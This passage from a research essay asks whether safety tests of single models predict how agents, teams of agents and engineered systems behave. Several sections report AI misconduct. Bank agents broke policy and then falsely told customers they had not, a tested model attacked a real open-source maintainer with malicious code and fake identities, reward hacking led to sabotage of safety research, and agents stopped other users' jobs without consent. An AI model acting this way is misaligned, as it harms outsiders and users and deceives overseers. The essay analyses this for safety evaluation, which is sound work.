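Map-reduce changed the score by only 0.4 points on average, but on the same questions Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. This cut Opus 4.6's lead over Llama 4 from 38 points, when the models were asked directly, to 2.4 points.

We can divide up the variation in these scores in the same way as for coding agents. The model accounts for 79% of it, the scaffold for less than 1%, and the pairing of model and scaffold for 20%. Across all four benchmarks, Gringras likewise found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But a scaffold can still matter to the safety of a particular model. Predicting Opus 4.6's score in map-reduce from its direct score and the average change would give 49.4%, while the actual score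 was 32.2%.

Gringras built the testing software largely with Opus 4.6, which might have given that model an advantage. Across the other models, map-reduce still lowered the average safety score by 5.6 points.

### Where the answer options went

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the choices. Suppose a passage describes a young man and an old man in a waiting room, and a question asks which of them is forgetful, with "cannot be determined" as one option. Map-reduce might turn this into a smaller question about what the passage suggests about each man's memory. The call that answers this smaller question isn't given the original question or its options. Only the final call, which combines the answers, is given them again.

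Gringras tracked markers of answer options through 150 runs of the map-reduce scaffold, which splits each question into smaller ones. The markers appeared in 75 of the 150 questions before splitting, but in only 8 of the 423 smaller questions afterward.

In another test, Gringras used 200 questions from the bias and misconceptions benchmarks and added the options back to every smaller question. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 90% of the loss for Opus 4.6, a little under two thirds for DeepSeek and Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

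Much of the decline on these benchmarks therefore came from a change in the questions the models saw, and doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become less safe. The direct test measured how the models answered multiple-choice questions, but the scaffold mostly sent them a different kind of question. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that scores would fall, but not by how much for each model.

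Removing the answer options does not by itself make answers more biased, since in a separate comparison models did better on the bias benchmark without options (99.2%) than with them (94.3%). The test that restored the options did not include the sycophancy benchmark, so it doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions on sycophancy. Gringras found a possible clue in the smaller questions. When these mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus 4.6 included such details about twice as often as Llama 4. Gringras looked for this correlation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

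The format of a question affects test results even without a scaffold. On matched sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 42% of multiple-choice answers and 75% of free-text answers, while GPT-5.2 did so in 57% and 60%, so which model looks less sycophantic depends on the format. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because software checked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the free text. The reported gap between formats on the bias benchmark has also changed between versions of the analysis, from 16.2 points in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier summary of the study, to 4.8 in the October version.

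Nothing in this study acted on the outside world, and every run ended with an answer to a benchmark question. The tools in ReAct could only calculate, search the question and take notes, and the model used them in about a quarter of its runs. The scaffolds changed the models' inputs and how the models processed those inputs. Gringras says the results concern stand-ins for safety, such as bias and sycophancy, and not serious harms. They show that a scaffold can change a safety score even when the agent only has to answer questions.

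### From answers to transfers

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested models in a simulated bank. The bank's policy banned transfers above $1,000 and any attempt to get around the limit by splitting a payment. The models received the same requests and policy twice, once as a chatbot that could only write text and once as an agent with a tool for sending money.

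As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the policy. As an agent, it broke the policy or tried to on 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B, as an agent, never broke the policy on ordinary requests but did on 76% of ambiguous ones.

These figures are weaker evidence against scaffold-generalization than they appear, because the comparison is not quite fair. A chatbot without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so part of the difference was certain before the experiment began. Yu and colleagues could only score whether the chatbot's words complied. A better control would ask the model to write the exact transfer command it would issue, without executing it. The input and the required output would then be almost the same in both conditions, and any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to the agent's ability to act.

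The study is also small, with 50 requests of each kind in each condition, and covers only two older models. Its abstract says that both complied perfectly as chatbots, but Mistral's chatbot answers broke the policy in 18% of requests that needed arithmetic and 18% of those that described an emergency. Mistral's rate as an agent was also 18% for the emergency requests, so the text-only test gave the right figure for those, but it rose to 57% for the arithmetic requests.

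Yu and colleagues also varied the software around the model. In one version, the bank blocked forbidden transfers. Llama 3.1 still tried to make them in 82% of the requests that needed arithmetic, but no forbidden payment went through. A developer who looked only at the accounts would have judged this agent safe, and would have been right as long as the block stayed in place. The number of attempts is a better guide to how the same model might behave in different software.

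Bisconti and colleagues also compared scaffolds in their office tests, counting how often agents complied with requests that would leave files in an unsafe state. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 20.5% of cases in their own minimal scaffold and 24.4% in Claude Code, so moving it to a commercial scaffold made little difference. GPT-5.3 in a version of the Codex scaffold complied in only 3.8% of cases, but it also did less of the harmless work it was asked to do.

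### A bank's rules in five scaffolds

Differences between agents can be studied without a chatbot. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four mid-sized open models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. Each model handled the same 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The agents could refund fees, process loan cancellations and send money, and they had to follow a 40-section manual. Software scored the record of their actions and messages, counting both forbidden actions and failures to do what a customer was entitled to.

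| Scaffold | Correct cases, all four models | Correct cases, Qwen3.8-flash-next |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow with the checks done in advance | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Loop in which the model chooses each step | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| The same loop, with the manual available only by search | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| The same loop, with a long customer history added | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The same loop, with a second call to the model approving each action | 92.1% | 93.6% |

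On average, the choice of scaffold made a difference of less than 5 points. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 11.5 points for Qwen and 1.9 points for deepseek-v4.1-flash. Qwen was the most compliant of the four models when a second call reviewed its actions and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules.

This resembles Gringras's result, with small effects on average and large ones for particular models, but the statistics are weak. Even if scaffolds had no effect, the best and worst of five scores, each from an independent sample of 156 cases, would typically differ by about 6 points. Huyut used the same cases in every scaffold, which reduces this noise, and the effect on Qwen remained clear in tests that allow for it. But the test of whether scaffolds affected the four models differently gave a p-value of 0.07, which means that if scaffolds affected all four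 alike, differences at least this large would arise about 7% of the time. Huyut calls this evidence suggestive.

Other studies of agents that act also disagree about whether the scaffold changes behavior. Huyut cites SABER, a benchmark of coding agents, in which three scaffolds produced nearly the same rate of harmful violations. In another study, the same model behaved differently in its vendor's scaffolds than in a shared one.

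Many of the bank's violations had little to do with the agents' values. The most common failure, in 154 conversations, was cancelling a loan when the rules did not allow it. These rules require counting days, for example to check whether a customer is still within a 14-day limit, and no scaffold fixed the problem. Reviewing each action did not help either, probably because the reviewing call made the same mistake. An isolated written test of date arithmetic might have predicted these failures better than a questionnaire about ethics, but it would have predicted a missing capability rather than a propensity.

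The agents did not reliably report what they had done. In 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline, then said it could not cancel the loan because the deadline had passed. Anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

The denials may not have been deliberate deception, but they still gave the customer false information about the loan. They were most common in the fixed workflow, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several cases the message corrected the date halfway through, when the cancellation was already on the list. The customer's scripted second message also assumed a refusal, which may have prompted one. Two language models identified the denials, and Huyut checked a sample of 100 conversations, so the 26%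 is approximate.

### A model that called the attack harmful

In July 2026, a safety test showed a larger gap between a model's judgement and its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, as it often does to find out what a model can do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems.

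AISI found that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI says that to its knowledge no real-world harm resulted (technical report, quoted in Willison, 2026).

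Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, and that the lack of an apparent solution pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI said it had not been clear that models needed this instruction after alignment training, which is meant to give them good values and behaviour. In effect, the testers had relied on that training to carry over to an agent with a difficult task and few restrictions.

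AISI was also unsure at first when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it took the scenario to be fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model had treated everything as an exercise, its conduct would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. This was a serious possibility. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents, reported days earlier, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic says Claude had been told in that testing that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. AISI, by contrast, had provided internet access on purpose.

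In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, its researchers replayed the scenario with changes. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so mistaking a real person for a fictional one cannot easily explain the attacks, unless the model disbelieved what the researchers told it. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

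This comes closer than any of the benchmarks to a direct test of scaffold-generalization, because it compares one model's answer about a situation with an agent's behaviour in the same situation. A questionnaire about whether the attack was harmful would have given a reassuring result. But judging an action harmful is different from predicting that you won't do it, and people often do things they correctly judge to be harmful. To find out whether Mythos 5 could predict its own behaviour, a tester would have to ask it what it would do and compare the answer with how often it attacked.

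Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test. The replays cannot show which is true, which makes it hard to predict how the models will behave elsewhere.

Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. This verdict is more credible because a company has an interest in judging its own product leniently. Anthropic had stressed in August that the model was intentionally running without its cyber safeguards, so AISI's test does not show how often the version sold to customers would act this way. The model's training, however, did not reliably prevent such conduct without those safeguards.

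A short test could easily have missed the behaviour. If each run independently had a 10 in 122 chance of an incident, a tester who did ten runs would have seen no incidents about 43% of the time.

### Does safety training carry over to agents?

Developers rely on a similar assumption when they train a model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers to short requests, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that this resembles a questionnaire more than an agent's work. Developers hope that good behaviour learned in text will continue when someone gives the model tools, memory and a long task.

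Good results in a language model's safety tests do not always carry over to agents built on it. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and then begun to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. After standard training from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat tests, which alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

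Kutasov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Teaching Claude Why*. In their experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing the choice oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

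The most obvious approach, training directly on cases like those in the test, improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits. Predicting an agent's behaviour from a single benchmark is therefore risky, because training can improve the score without improving much else.

The two results are compatible. MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to misbehave and used a standard method, whereas Kutasov and colleagues used material that explains or illustrates good conduct. Perhaps a model that learns reasons for behaving well can apply what it learned in more situations than one that learns which answers people prefer. But the experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, and a test made of fictional dilemmas differs from the work an agent does.

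If text training is not enough, a developer could train the model as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this but note that other companies will put the model into scaffolds its developer has never seen. Good behaviour would then have to carry over from one scaffold to another, and results from Gringras and Huyut suggest that whether it does depends on the model.

Transfer does not yet seem to be the norm. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had shown that training on advice could change what a model does.

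## Do agents that behave well alone behave well together?

Testing a complete agent removes the need to infer its actions from a model's answers. But people also run agents in teams or let them deal with other people's agents, and each agent is then part of a larger system. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when trying to predict how a group of people will behave from tests of its members.

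### Intelligent people in groups

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) tested whether groups have a general ability of their own, as individuals do. The researchers first measured people's intelligence individually and assigned them at random to 40 groups of three. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The groups' results had a correlation of 0.52 with their collective intelligence, while the correlation with their members' average intelligence was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

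A second study gave an architectural design task to 152 groups and to 63 other people working alone. For the people working alone, intelligence and performance had a correlation of 0.33. For the groups, the correlation between performance and members' average intelligence was again 0.18. Testing people individually therefore seemed to predict how they would perform alone but not together.

That drop is less striking than it looks. Averaging reduces variation, so the average intelligence of randomly formed groups of three varies only about 58% as much as individual intelligence. If intelligence helped groups as much as individuals, and other influences on performance varied as much for groups as for individuals, the reduced variation alone would lower the correlation from 0.33 to about 0.20. Chance could also produce the whole difference in samples of this size.

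Other researchers dispute the collective factor itself. Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They argued that some participants' lack of effort may have inflated the correlations between scores on different tasks. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Some of their tasks came from IQ tests, which may partly explain their high figure.

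Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined the available studies in *g versus c*. Collective intelligence had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. But every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the collective intelligence factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least partly. In earlier meta-analyses, which covered other kinds of studies, group performance had a correlation of 0.28 with members' IQ.

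The original camp has since published a larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which again found strong support for the factor, in 1,356 groups. According to Carnegie Mellon University, how a group collaborated was about twice as important as its members' skill for predicting its collective intelligence.

The dispute is still open, but it matters less for prediction than for psychology. Even at a correlation of 0.28, members' average IQ accounts for only about 8% of the variation in group performance. That is useful to an employer who forms hundreds of teams, but it is little help in predicting how any one team will do.

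### A bias that appears only in company

Groups of agents are easier to study, since researchers can copy an agent exactly and control everything it reads. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game, which works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of possible names (single letters, in random order) and a record of its last five rounds. The record gives its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it won or lost.
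3. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

The instructions did not mention a wider population or reward general agreement. The populations still settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds.

In one version, the only names were Q and M. Agents with an empty record had no clear preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 tries. Yet populations of agents favoured one letter, and Llama 3.1 populations favoured M so strongly that a population that began in complete agreement on Q switched to M by itself.

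The explanation is how an agent responds to its record. After one round, Llama 3.1 treated the letters almost equally. It nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. After two rounds, however, it chose M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely records. When an agent had failed to match, switched letters, and failed again, it returned to its first letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. Each agent's choices then entered other agents' records, so a modest preference could spread through the population.

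The agents were unbiased only when tested with an empty record. Ashery and colleagues found the source of the bias by giving a single agent different records, which is still an isolated test. With two names and up to five remembered rounds, there are only 1,365 possible records. A tester could try them all on one agent and simulate the population from the results, without letting any agents interact. With ten names, there are more than 10 billion possible records, and the tester would have to guess which ones matter.

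The simpler test did predict the outcome in another version of the experiment. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn, and the population settled on A. These experiments used older models, identical agents and meaningless letters, so they show that a collective bias can arise this way but not how often it does in practical work.

### Why teams of agents acted less safely

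In a higher-stakes task, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026, *Aligning AI Teams*) had agents write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, while a missed case was fatal. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even perfect software would have to treat 27 of those 28 to meet the safety goal, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445. The finished software therefore shows which goal the agents favoured.

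In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, who could not message each other. All nine agents used the same model.

When that model was Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who chose the model with the smallest gap on the news task for the sepsis team would have chosen the one with the largest gap on the sepsis task.

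Treating fewer patients serves the business goal, so a lower safety score is not simply a mistake here. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard because that agent considered the whole problem.

To find out why teams chose differently, the researchers had another model read the records of each run. It noted whether any agent had tested the complete software on real data, whether any had noticed that the software would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18 points when the researchers adjusted for testing, to 17 when they also adjusted for noticing the harm, and to 4 when they added attempts to fix it.

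This pattern fits diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in emergencies where each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. A coder that finishes its own module and leaves the rest alone is following its instructions, but if all eight do this, nobody checks the whole program. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers, though. The model that read the records had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced what it identified. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

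Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat on the sepsis task.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams' scores into the range of single agents' scores. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind single agents. The written requirements seem to have made agents more cautious without making them test more often, while the safety lead got the testing done. All the models were from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may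 respond differently.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The agents in those teams had a common task. Agents that work for different people may have to compete for the same budget or calendar. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

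| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Value of the jobs completed, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers need changes merged before a deadline | Value of the changes merged, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
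| Friends share a food order or a booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often | About half as often |

The causes varied by setting. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In the shared orders, an agent often checked out before reading a message that another agent had already sent.

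The comparison changes more than the number of agents, because the single agent also receives every user's request in one place. This mattered a lot for some models. When each patient's information was scattered over several calls to the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 93% of the time as a single agent and 57% as a team. When each patient gave all the information in one call, the figures were 97% and 93%. But for Opus 5, the gap between the single agent and the team was 12 to 14 points in both cases.

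Group scores can also hide how agents treat other users. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a tester who looked only at the total would have preferred those runs.

The teams' failures were often fixable. A team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first helped Claude teams of four and eight outperform the single agent in the computing setting. In the clinic, three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%: not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call.

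### When tests of one agent do predict the team

Although teams usually did worse than single agents in the clinic, the ranking of models changed little. With scattered information, GPT-5.6-sol fell from first place as a single agent to third as a team, but the other four models stayed in the same order. With complete information, Qwen3.8-max fell from second to fourth, and the others stayed in the same order. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but single-agent tests would have been a reasonable guide for choosing a model.

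Such tests can also help predict which team structure suits a task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and similar amounts of computing. The agents in a team worked independently, exchanged messages with each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both of the last two. Across 260 configurations, the effect of using a team ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, to a 70% decline on planning tasks whose steps depend on each other.

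Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results, based on how well a single agent did, the features of the task and measurements of how the teams coordinated. For configurations left out of the fit, the model picked the best of the five structures 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting scores, explaining only 37% of their variation. Rankings were also easier to predict than scores in the forecasts for scaffolds.

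This work produced a simple rule that adding agents tends to help if a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt if it solves more. In a check, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. That is impressive, although each combination had only 20 tasks.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, where a simulated customer supplies information bit by bit. They ran about 7,950 conversations, each handled by a single agent or a team of three. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed their checks, and tied in the other. The rule correctly predicted losses where single agents were strong, but it also predicted a benefit in two combinations where the team lost by 13 and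 22 points, and it was less accurate overall than always predicting that the single agent would do better.

This test may have understated how well a team can do. The team's planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that another agent had to use, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi also tried only one kind of team, while Kim and colleagues tried four and used the best result to represent teamwork. Still, a company that relied on the rule would have chosen the wrong structure in those two cases, so it should test the team it intends to use.

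### Supplying the other agents' messages

Some group failures would show up in a test of one agent if the tester gave the agent the information it would receive in the group. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a clear case. Nine agents each had to send a job to resource A, which could complete six, or resource B, which could complete two. They could not see each other's choices. In each of 24 runs with a Haiku model, all nine chose A after reading that it had recently completed a job. B went unused, so the group completed six jobs instead of a possible eight.

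A single agent given the same record would presumably also have chosen A. Since the others were identical and read the same text, the tester could have predicted from its choice that all nine would crowd into A. To see that this was a problem, the tester would also need to know the two capacities, because each choice looks sensible alone. If each agent had instead picked A at random, with a probability of about three in four, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average without communicating.

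A similar test might have revealed the sepsis teams' problem in advance. The tester could give one coder the manager's instructions for a single module, along with finished software that misses many patients, and see whether the coder runs the software and reports the problem. A separate test could check whether the manager makes anyone responsible for the software as a whole. Srinivasan and colleagues did not run these tests, but they found that testing the software and making someone responsible for all of it both mattered.

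In the clinic, too, many failures happened even though the agent handling the case had the information it needed. When patients' information was scattered, that agent had all the relevant facts by its last action in 57% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to see a patient in time. A test that gave one agent those facts and asked it to book an appointment could therefore have shown that it tended not to move routine patients.

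For the shared orders, the same approach could be misleading. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order, the user's request had been sent to the agent that placed it, but that agent had read the request in time in only 47% to 67%. Agents that had read the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that had not. A tester who gave an agent the message directly would measure the higher rate and miss how often agents fail to read the message in time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the orders without that change.

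The tester also has to know what the other agents would write. Messages copied from an earlier run of the group are realistic, but someone has to run the group to get them. If the tested agent's reply differs from the one in the original run, the rest of the copied conversation may no longer fit. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the difficulty grows with the number of organisations involved. A company that runs every agent can record their messages and repeat the test whenever it changes one of them. On the open internet, its agent may meet agents the company has never seen, whose owners can change them without telling anyone.

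## How do engineers argue from tested parts to a safe whole?

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and power stations can rarely test a whole system often enough to show that it is safe, so they test the parts and use explicit rules to combine the results. Each rule is valid only under certain conditions, and a system can fail badly when one of those conditions is not met.

### Parts in series and spares in parallel

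Engineers call a system that works only if all its parts work a series system. Suppose such a system has three parts, each of which works 99% of the time. If the parts fail independently, the system works 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.0% of the time. Its reliability barely depends on whether the failures are independent. At worst, no two failures ever coincide, so the three 1% failure rates add up and the system works 97% of the time. If the failures always coincide, it works 99% of the time.

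Independence matters much more for spares. Suppose that two pumps each fail one time in ten, and that either can do the job alone. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both, such as a power cut. Such an event happens 1% of the time, and each pump also fails by itself 9% of the time, so

P(both fail) ≈ 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0181,

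or about 1.8%. A third pump would reduce the risk to 0.1% if failures were independent, but only to about 1.1% with the shared cause. No number of extra pumps can bring it below 1%.

Testing each pump on a bench gives a failure rate of 10% whether the two pumps fail independently or from a shared cause. To find a shared cause, engineers have to look at how the pumps are arranged and notice, for example, that both use the same power supply. Shared failures are often too rare to count, so engineers may use a checklist about the system's design and maintenance to estimate β, the proportion of failures that are shared.

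### Do separately written programs fail separately?

A second copy of a program is a poor backup because it contains the same mistakes. N-version programming, proposed in the 1970s, addresses this by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. The system then takes a majority vote among the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

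Each program was very good on its own: six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

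Knight and Leveson noted that the result might not extend to other programs, and most of their students had little professional experience. But Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same problem when they gave the specification to AI coding agents. Among the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many programs that had to find the smallest circle containing three points instead found the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger.

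Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on an average of only about 0.3 cases.

That difference matters most for systems that must almost never fail. If a flight-control program may fail at most once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine, to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. They could instead combine two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide only once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of the failures are shared, both programs fail together about once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification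 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at this level either.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

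P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For error rates of 10% and 5%, independence gives 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, the chance rises to 2.1%.

Choosing models from different families does not reliably solve this. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Using better models may also help less than we would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard were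 both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When more accurate models were wrong, they agreed more often.

Adding more models quickly stops helping. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth roughly

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible. But a vote can also do worse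 than its best member on questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one.

Even measuring the correlation between every pair of models may not be enough to predict how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models a set of maths questions. On 5.2% of the questions, every model was wrong, but a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 questions, and every model would also appear to fail a question if its answer key were wrong.

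Mixing models still has some value. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested votes among five AI-written programs on 224 problems. When different models wrote the programs, voting achieved 44% of the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed, compared with 24% when one model wrote all five. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a developer updates a model. It also points out that an ensemble has no way to check the specification it judges work against. If the specification is wrong, even programs that fail independently may agree on the wrong behaviour.

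### Contracts between components

Engineers can make specifications easier to combine by writing them as contracts. A contract consists of an assumption about a component's inputs and a guarantee about its behavior if the assumption holds. If one component guarantees Q whenever P is true, and the next guarantees R whenever Q is true, the two together guarantee R whenever P is true. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

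Wimsatt's amplifiers, whose behaviour depends on their order, could have these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier A | The input is at most 2 volts | The output is twice the input |
| Amplifier B | The input is at most 10 volts | The output is ten times the input |

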